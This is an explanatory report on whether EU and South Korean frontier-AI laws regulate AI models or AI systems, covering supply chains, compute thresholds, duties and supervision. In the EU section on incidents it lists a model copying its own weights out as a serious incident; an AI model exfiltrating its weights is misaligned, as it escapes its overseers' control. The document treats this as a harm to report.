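# Models and systems as the regulated object in EU and Korean frontier AI rules

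## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system, and why must a law choose?

An AI model is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. An AI system is a working application that contains one or more models and the other parts needed to use them, such as a chat window, a database or a safety filter. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The European Union and South Korea have both passed general AI laws that include safety duties for AI trained with the most computing power. The laws differ on whether those duties apply to the model or the system, which matters a great deal to a company that builds its product on somebody else's model.

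Engineers and legislators have long used "model" and "system" loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and they note that the EU's law never defines "AI model" on its own. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, meaning the numbers that training sets. Under this definition, weights are part of the model, as is an adapter, a small add-on of trained numbers that a company attaches to a model it otherwise leaves unchanged. The definition excludes system prompts (the standing text instructions that an application feeds to its model) and databases that the application searches while it runs. An AI agent, which joins a model to memory and tools and acts over many steps, is a system.

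The test gives unclear results for safety filters. A filter that is a trained classifier seems to pass it, yet Sun and colleagues elsewhere count filters as parts of the system. Companies add to the confusion by selling the whole system as a "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level filters.

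### From training run to customer

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company, here called A, trains a language model. A second, B, adapts it to medicine and builds the app, using data from two unrelated hospitals. This section extends the example with a clinic that buys the app.

A starts with pre-training, in which software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. This is often the stage that takes the most computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments initiated. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and that cost alone is enough reason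 for B not to develop its own. A then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples and feedback until it performs the intended tasks well. By now A knows what went into the training data and which tests the model failed. A will know the model better than anyone further down the chain, but it knows nothing about doctors' visits.

A can let others use its model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets B's software send text to the model and receive its answer. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. With an API, A can monitor use, cut off a customer, and change or withdraw the model. But as Hopkins and colleagues point out, an update by A may break B's app in ways that B cannot fix from its end. With open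 weights, B has its own copy, which A's updates do not change. But A cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

B now fine-tunes the model itself, using the hospitals' data. If A offers the model only through an API, this usually happens on A's machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this as joint production, in which the upstream company contributes the model and computing power and the downstream company contributes specialist data and expertise. Its example is two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. B ends up with altered weights but learns very little about the original ones. In an August 2026 filing to the Korean government, BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that a company that fine-tunes a model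 gains no access to the base model's training data, architecture, evaluation results or known limitations. This is usually true of training data, but the claim is too broad for open-weight models, whose architecture anyone can inspect.

The remaining step is integration, in which B writes a system prompt, connects the model to the clinic's patient files, adds filters and designs the screens. This work changes what the product does but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Only the clinic, which uses the app, sees which summaries are wrong in practice. A may never hear of an accident unless someone downstream reports it. The clinic may also continue training the model on its own data. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions of AI many legislators have borrowed, mentions this as a normal possibility.

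Real supply chains also include infrastructure companies, data providers and intermediaries (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025). Hopkins and colleagues observe that each participant typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes its suppliers' suppliers, but seldom the whole chain. If A's pre-training data already included one hospital's records, the app might be overconfident about cases resembling those records, and B would have no reason to look for the problem. It is also hard to work out from the finished model whose contribution caused a given mistake.

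A also sells the same model to other customers. BSA notes that one language model may be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. A flaw in the model's weights can appear in all of them, while a badly written system prompt at B affects B's customers.

### Training compute

Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists. To single out the most capable models, both the EU and Korea have therefore turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law, would take some 53,000 such chips a week.

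The count itself is simple multiplication:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the chips reach. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report from a developer that continued the training of existing models, applies this method. In one short stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, which comes to about 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer added up the stages for its larger Thomson model and got about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU figure.

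The main argument for using compute as a measure is based on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors, which tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add the practical advantages that a company can estimate the figure before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and a high threshold spares small firms because compute costs money. They recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and warn against using it alone to determine which safety measures a company must take.

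Later developments support that caution. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training could already raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from such techniques and from extra computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds do not count this run-time computation. Thresholds meant to catch exceptional models may also end up covering many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

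Training compute describes a model, because it is the computation used to produce the model's weights. B's screens, prompts and patient database do not add to it. Run-time computation, by contrast, depends heavily on how B sets up its system.

### What the choice of object decides

A law that regulates models needs criteria that apply without knowing the eventual use, such as training compute or performance on tests of dangerous abilities. A law that regulates systems can base its rules on what the product is for. The same model might be used in a translation app and in a tool that sorts job applications, and a regulator of systems would have good reason to treat the two differently, even though the weights are identical.

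The choice also affects when duties can begin. Duties on a model can start when A first offers it to anyone, or even during training, since A can forecast the compute. Duties on a system, such as B's app, can start only once the system exists, and B may not yet have thought of the app when A's duties begin.

Most importantly, the choice determines whom the authorities deal with. Sun and colleagues describe a case that shows why this matters. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write explicit text and that their app only exposed this ability. The court held them responsible for what they had done around the model, including changing the system prompts and configuring the safety constraints. The developers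 appealed.

When the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023, its order was directed at a system, but part of its complaint concerned the model. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures and user-rights mechanisms, and did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the data it had already used. OpenAI ran both the model and the system, so the order reached the company responsible for the model. If a firm in Milan had offered the service using OpenAI's model through an API, the order would have applied to a company that could not change the weights.

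### The two laws

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates both AI systems and AI models. It sets four levels of risk for systems, as the *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains. It also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds further duties for the most advanced. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers whose models were already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The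 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Many of the Act's duties on systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed some rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Article 32 requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents where training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP and further conditions are met, but it attaches these duties to AI systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to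 the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In March 2026 MSIT launched a working group to review the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether Article 32 should attach to models or to systems. Drafting of amendments began in September, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee resolved to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

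Suppose company A is in California or Hangzhou, and company B is in Lyon or Seoul. B and its customers are local, but B did not train the base model and may be unable to explain it. A could explain the model, but it is abroad and may never have heard of the clinic. The law must settle who is responsible for a foreign base model inside a local product.

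## What does the EU regulate when it regulates a general-purpose model?

The EU divides responsibility along the supply chain. A company that supplies a model with many possible uses has duties regardless of what others build with it. If another company builds an app with the model, that company's duties depend on what the app is for. The original proposal for the AI Act contained only the rules for systems, such as the app.

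### How a law on systems acquired a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law on AI systems. It sorted them mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use that a supplier states in its instructions and sales material. A tool for ranking job applicants was high-risk, but a spam filter was not. A language model sold for any use has no particular purpose to classify, so it did not fit this scheme. Its developer could have ended up with few duties or none, while a company that gave the model a purpose would have been responsible for the whole system.

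Member state governments in the Council first tried to solve this within the rules for systems. Their common position of December 2022, adopted the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, covered "general purpose AI systems". It would have applied high-risk requirements to systems that customers might put to a high-risk use, with the form of those requirements to be worked out later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed regulating the model itself. Its version placed duties on the providers of "foundation models", large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whether the provider sold the model alone or inside a product.

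France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, arguing that the risk lies in applications and not in the underlying technology. They wanted codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding duties. The December 2023 compromise kept the duties binding, but made them fairly light for most models and reserved the heavier ones for the most capable. It also let companies show compliance by following a code of practice.

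The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later gave two reasons for having rules on models. First, companies like B need to understand a model well to build it into a product and meet their own legal duties, and they depend on A for that understanding. Second, the most advanced models may carry "systemic risks", which come from the model's abilities and can spread to everything built on it. No single company like B can deal with these risks alone.

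### The definitions

The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish AI systems from general-purpose AI models. An AI system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and is suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A "general-purpose AI system", such as ChatGPT, is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. It falls under the rules for systems, while the chapter on models applies to the model inside it.

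The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, so interpreting the term depends heavily on recital 97. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. As the European Commission quotes it in its answers to companies, recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, "for example a user interface", to become systems. On this wording, adding even a bare chat window to a model would make a system. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, so an agent is normally a system with a regulated model inside, and the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

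The choice of object also limits who can have duties. A provider is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act defines deployers, importers and distributors only in relation to systems, so the clinic that uses B's app is a deployer of the app but has no role under the chapter on models. B is a "downstream provider", meaning a provider of a system that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or somebody else's.

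Some of the Act's wording still shows that it started as a law on systems. The Act defines "training data" as data for training an AI system, although developers train models. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but model providers must report serious incidents too. The European Commission deals with this by applying the definition's list of harms to models, including death, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out.

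Regulating models also requires deciding where one model ends and the next begins. On Sun and colleagues' definition, every round of fine-tuning would produce a slightly different model. The Commission's guidelines use a broader definition, under which a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The provider therefore keeps one set of documents up to date across versions, and its duty to assess risk continues for as long as the model is in use. If another company makes the changes, a different test applies, based on how much computation they required.

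These guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the chapter on models and says it will follow the interpretation in them. It does not seem to have revised that interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists Commission guidelines up to 20 July 2026 and gives only the July 2025 version for models. The Commission's AI Office has since added an FAQ, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

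### Which models are general-purpose?

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, and the Commission decided that a list of required abilities would not be feasible. Under the rough test in its guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The figure comes from another recital, which gives models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as examples of general models. Compute combines size and data in one number. A widely used approximation counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its consultation, but raised it after concluding that the smaller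 models among its reference examples were research projects by universities and non-profits and did not represent what the Act should cover.

The second part of the test reflects the Commission's view that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other type of output. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission includes them because they can produce almost any picture on request.

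Either part of the test can give the wrong result, and the guidelines allow exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is above the threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. A chess or weather model of that size fails the test because it generates none of the listed outputs. A model below 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually general. If B's app used a separate speech recogniser alongside A's language model, only the language model would come under the chapter on models.

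The test covers many models. When the guidelines came out, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

### The upper tier

Articles 51 and 52 create a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. By the approximation above, training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same 17 trillion tokens takes about this much compute.

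For the lower threshold, providers count only the operations that contribute directly to adjusting the model's parameters, but for this tier the European Commission says they should generally count all computation that adds to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 practice examples with an AI model and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments that only informed the engineers.

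The guidelines also exclude the compute that went into a "parent" model used for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, usually larger, model. A distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability and still be below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to treat it as a later version of the parent or bring it into the upper tier by a separate decision. The exclusion also gives a developer a reason to sell the smaller model and keep the parent in-house.

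A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts, and the notice may be due before the model exists. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have a model slightly above the threshold. This duty is hard to reconcile with the definition, which excludes models in development.

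The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level, and it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. As the leading models improve, the provider of a model just above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to get that model out of the class. This will matter more if the number of models above the threshold grows as fast as forecast. The Commission can also change the threshold.

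A provider cannot use safeguards to remove its model from the systemic-risk class. The Commission holds that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Suppose a provider sells access to a very capable model only through a service with strict filters. The filters help the provider meet its duties, but they do not change the classification, which depends on the model's capabilities.

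The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria it mentions include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Annex XIII of the Act presumes a high impact on the market once the provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Tools and users depend on how people deploy a model, so even this part of the law covers more than the model's weights. A designated provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

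### Two layers of duties

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The duties below follow the list in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The last column shows what a company would need to carry them out.

| Duty | Models covered | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | All general-purpose models | Records of the training process, data, compute and energy use |
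| Information for downstream providers | All general-purpose models | Knowledge of the model's abilities and limits, and of where its data came from |
| Policy to comply with copyright law | All general-purpose models | Control over the collection of training data |
| Public summary of training content | All general-purpose models | Knowledge of the training data |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk only | Access to the model and skilled testers |
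| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Control over development, and knowledge of how people use the model |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Reports from companies and users downstream |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Systemic risk only | Control over the places where the weights are stored |

Nearly all of the four duties in Article 53 require access to the training process. B could not write A's technical documentation, because that includes the design of the training run and the data used in it. B also could not apply a copyright policy to text that A collected years ago. Such a policy must, among other things, identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs, which is possible only while somebody is choosing the data.

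The duties for systemic risk vary more. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and an outsider with good access can do it, sometimes better than the developer. Mitigation is harder for an outsider. The Commission expects risk assessment and mitigation to run through the model's whole life, which on its reading starts with pre-training, before B is a customer. Some measures, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, are open only to A, while whoever runs the model can take others, such as monitoring how customers use it. Incident reporting depends on information flowing from B to A, since A has to report harm that its model causes directly or indirectly.

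It makes sense, then, that the Act puts these duties on the company that develops the model or has it developed. If the law placed all eight on B, B would have to obtain most of what it needed by contract, from a supplier that might refuse. The information A must pass to B is supposed to reduce this dependence. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and integration requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. That should help B choose a suitable model and test its app, but it is much less than A has to keep ready for the AI Office.

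### What happens when the model goes into a system

A general-purpose model keeps its legal status when someone builds it into a product. Under Recital 97, the rules for models should also apply when they are part of an AI system. If A puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, A has the duties for models as well as any duties for systems. If B builds the chatbot with A's model, A normally remains responsible for the model and B becomes responsible for the system.

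The duties for a system depend on its use. A provider of a high-risk system needs risk management, logs, good data, human oversight and instructions for the deployer. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Many other systems face no specific requirements. In its answers to companies, the European Commission recalls estimating, when it prepared its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would be in this group.

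If the translation app and the tool for sorting job applications from the previous section both run on A's model, A has the same duties in both cases. The app's maker may have almost no duties, while the sorting tool's maker will have the full set for high-risk systems once the postponed rules for uses such as recruitment start in December 2027. Until then, A is more heavily regulated than either maker.

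The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this date but left Articles 51 to 55 and the definitions of models and systems unchanged. One of its provisions shows how hard models and systems are to separate in practice. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the supply of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to systems not intended for this, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus lists possible safeguards that include cleaning the data and training the model to refuse, as well as prompt design, filters and ways to report abuse.

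The ban applies to systems, so it binds B, the company that supplies the image app. If B rents its model from A, it can write filters and restrict prompts, but it probably cannot clean A's training data. The Omnibus partly allows for this by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the specific system. Still, B must achieve a result that may depend on work only A can do.

The rules for high-risk systems address the same gap by requiring a written agreement between the supplier of a model inside a high-risk system and the provider of that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A's duty here comes from the rules for systems and depends on what B builds.

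### Who supervises

Supervision is also split between models and systems. The Commission alone enforces the chapter on models, through its AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. Article 75 sets out the exceptions.

The original *EU AI Act* gave the AI Office powers over a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Omnibus makes this authority exclusive and extends it to cases where the model and system come from different companies in the same "undertaking", roughly the same corporate group. A group can no longer put its chatbot under a national regulator by placing the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

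National authorities still supervise some AI systems when the same company made both the model and the system. These include AI in products covered by EU product law, such as medical devices, and AI for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts. National authorities also supervise most deployers. If a bank in Lisbon uses a chatbot that company A built on its own model, the AI Office supervises A, and the Portuguese authorities supervise the bank.

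| Situation | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A offers a chatbot built on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A sells a medical device built on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
| B builds an ordinary app on A's model | AI Office | National authority |
| B's app is part of a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office |

The arrangement would have simplified the ChatGPT case in Italy, at least under this law. One authority could now examine both the service and the model, because OpenAI makes both. Other regulators still handle data protection. The firm in Milan that uses OpenAI's model through an API would have two supervisors, an Italian one for the service and the AI Office for the model.

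The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Those powers include demanding access to a model to test it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page records that an implementing regulation setting out the procedure took effect on 10 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) notes that the AI Office had reportedly sent more than 30 requests for information to model providers by early September.

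The AI Office and national authorities need information from each other. B can complain to the AI Office if it believes that A is breaking the rules for models. A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to investigate, and the Omnibus gives the Office four months to say whether it will act. Article 75 also lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the model inside a high-risk system it is investigating, if it cannot get that information itself. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An authority in Lyon can therefore get records of a developer in California through the AI Office, although this procedure will have little use before the high-risk rules start to apply.

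## What does Korea regulate when it sets a compute threshold for AI systems?

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI business operators to ensure the safety of "an AI system" once its cumulative training computation reaches a level set by presidential decree. The Act covers the most heavily trained AI in this one short article and has no chapter on models. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates the article literally and describes its origin. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, criticizes the law and is also involved in its reform as a member of the national AI strategy committee, which has called for changes to the Act.

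Article 32 is difficult to apply because training compute is a property of models, and a system may contain one or more models along with parts that are not trained. The Act has no rule for calculating a system's compute from that of its models.

### The definitions

The Act defines "AI system" but not "AI model", and the word "model" appears in none of the article titles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English index (2026). Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence" very broadly, as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. In CSET's translation, an "AI system" is an AI-based system with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability that, for a given objective, infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real or virtual environments. Article 2 also defines AI technology,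 high-impact AI and generative AI and, according to a summary in the Vietnamese legal magazine Pháp luật và Phát triển, business operators, users and affected persons.

The Korean Act's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's, since both depend on inference and autonomy. But the Korean Act has no counterpart to recital 97 of the EU Act, which separates models from systems. Suppose company A runs its model on its own servers and sells access through an API, with no chat window. In the EU, A is supplying a model, but in Korea it could be supplying an AI system, because the software on its servers takes an input and infers a result. Weights that A publishes for download are harder to fit into the Korean definition, because they don't infer anything until someone runs them.

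Other articles give some support to this wide reading of "system". Article 34, for example, applies to an operator that provides high-impact AI "or a product or service using it". The Act therefore distinguishes AI from the products that use it, and an "AI system" could be the AI underlying those products, close to what the EU calls a model. However, the definition of high-impact AI supports a narrower reading. It covers AI systems in listed fields of use, such as hiring, drinking water and medical devices, and a general-purpose model has no field of use until someone builds a product with it. Park notes that MSIT's guidelines do not clarify whether such a model can be high-impact AI.

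Lawyers who explain Article 32 to companies use both "model" and "system". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) applies the article to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* applies it to an "AI model" if "the system" meets the criteria. Park also uses both terms, although he points out that the decree covers systems.

### Where the provision came from

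Park places Article 32 in line with two international statements on the risks of advanced AI, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. He also thinks it drew some inspiration from SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. California later passed a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both Californian texts apply a threshold of 10^26 operations to models, while Korea applies the same threshold to systems.

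Park observes that the Korean rule also applies to AI systems in general, while the Californian law covers only general-purpose models. A system that only drives cars could therefore come under Article 32 if its training took enough compute and it met the decree's other conditions. The EU's chapter on models would not cover it, because its model performs only one kind of task.

Park's history of the Act suggests that the drafters may not have given much thought to the word "system", though he does not explain why they chose it. Most of the Act's regulatory part is a milder version of the EU AI Act, whose original rules were about systems and their uses, so the term "AI system" was already available. MSIT also wanted the law passed quickly. A committee of the National Assembly merged nineteen bills into one in November 2024. On 17 December, the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee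 argued for passing the bill first and amending it later to fix anything unfinished, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

### The three conditions

Article 32 itself mentions only compute. The Enforcement Decree, which the government issued on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, sets the level and adds two further conditions. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet all three:

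1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Park's reading of the final decree leaves little doubt that compute alone is not enough to bring an AI system under the rule, though some accounts make the rule look stricter. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), which describes the September 2025 drafts, presents high compute and high risk as alternatives. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) first lists the three conditions as cumulative but later treats any AI above the compute threshold as covered.

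The compute condition is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Park cites Epoch AI estimates published by March 2026, which put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. He judges that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that probably only a few American ones had. He calls these projections speculative, and they exclude anything released since. If they are roughly right, Korea's rule initially applied only to foreign technology.

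The second and third conditions require judgement. What counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time, as does the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, so a system that qualifies in 2026 may not qualify a few years later. This could matter if dozens of models pass 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, as forecasters expect. BSA quotes the state-of-the-art condition as referring to AI "constructed and operated" with the most advanced technology, which fits a running service better than a set of weights.

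The third condition depends even more on the choice of object. Dangerous abilities belong to the model itself, but the size of their impact also depends on who can use the model, for what and with which safeguards. In the EU, filters do not change a model's classification, but in Korea an operator could argue that its filters reduce the system's level of risk, so the system does not meet the third condition. The decree's wording seems to allow that argument. If MSIT accepted it, the operator would have no duty under Article 32 to keep the filters working.

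### The duties

Under Article 32, an operator whose system meets the conditions must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents, and submit the results of this work to MSIT. According to Park, MSIT interprets these duties as falling on AI developers.

Korea's list of requirements is shorter than the EU's. It does not expressly include adversarial testing, protecting the weights against theft, or giving information to companies that build on the model. Operators may still have to do some of this in practice, since they can hardly assess the risks of an advanced system without testing it. Baker Botts reports that the draft safety guideline included good practices for adversarial testing (red-teaming).

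The penalties are also much smaller. MSIT can order a company to correct a violation or suspend the activity, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) includes ignoring a corrective order among the violations that carry a fine, but not a breach of Article 32 itself. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore first receive an order, and would risk a fine only if it disobeyed. For a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a suspension order is a more serious threat than the fine.

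Article 32 instructs the minister to set out the details in a notice, which is binding, unlike MSIT's guidelines. The ministry published a first draft in September 2025. It would have required operators to submit their results within three months of confirming that a system was covered, within one month of a material change or new risk, and every year after that. The deadline for serious incidents would have been seven days.

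The draft Notice of August 2026 is stricter about incidents. Under its Article 8, an operator must tell MSIT about a safety accident within 24 hours of learning of it. The operator must report on the first response within seven days of that notification and on the outcome within 15 days of it. The outcome report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

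BSA objects that 15 days is too short to analyze the cause properly, and that the draft does not specify whether the 24 hours begin when a company suspects an accident or when it confirms one. The second objection is stronger, because a company cannot comply with a deadline whose start is unclear. BSA also contrasts the 24 hours with the EU's 15-day limit for most serious incidents, but that limit applies to high-risk systems. The EU's duty to report "without undue delay", which applies to models with systemic risk, is a closer comparison.

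### Two models in one system

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that sends easy questions to one model and difficult ones to another, and that each model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the Article 32 threshold applies to each model separately, neither reaches 10^26 FLOP and the chatbot is not covered. If it applies to the combined training compute of all models in the system, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the chatbot meets the first condition for coverage. The EU would classify each model separately, even when they are combined in one chatbot, and presume that both belong to its upper tier.

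The literal text of Article 32 supports adding the two models' compute, because it refers to the cumulative compute of a system and B's system contains both. But the total makes little sense as a measure of danger. The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the compute used to train it. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each do not together have the ability of one trained with twice as much. The chatbot uses only one of them for each question, so its answers are at best about as good as the better model's. Counting the total would also mean that a product letting customers choose among ten models of 10^25 FLOP each reaches the threshold, while B could avoid it by selling the two models as separate chatbots.

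Adding up training compute also requires a rule for training that models share. The two models might both come from a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with 10^25 FLOP of further training for each. Counting the base model twice gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but counting it once gives 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. B may not be able to calculate the total if it rents the models from companies that do not publish their training compute.

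Looking at the whole system has some merit, because models can do more together than alone, for instance when one plans a task, a second carries it out and a third checks the work. But the gain depends on how the developer connects the models and how long they run, and neither affects their training compute. A regulator worried about such combinations would do better to test them than to rely on training compute.

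### One model in a hundred systems

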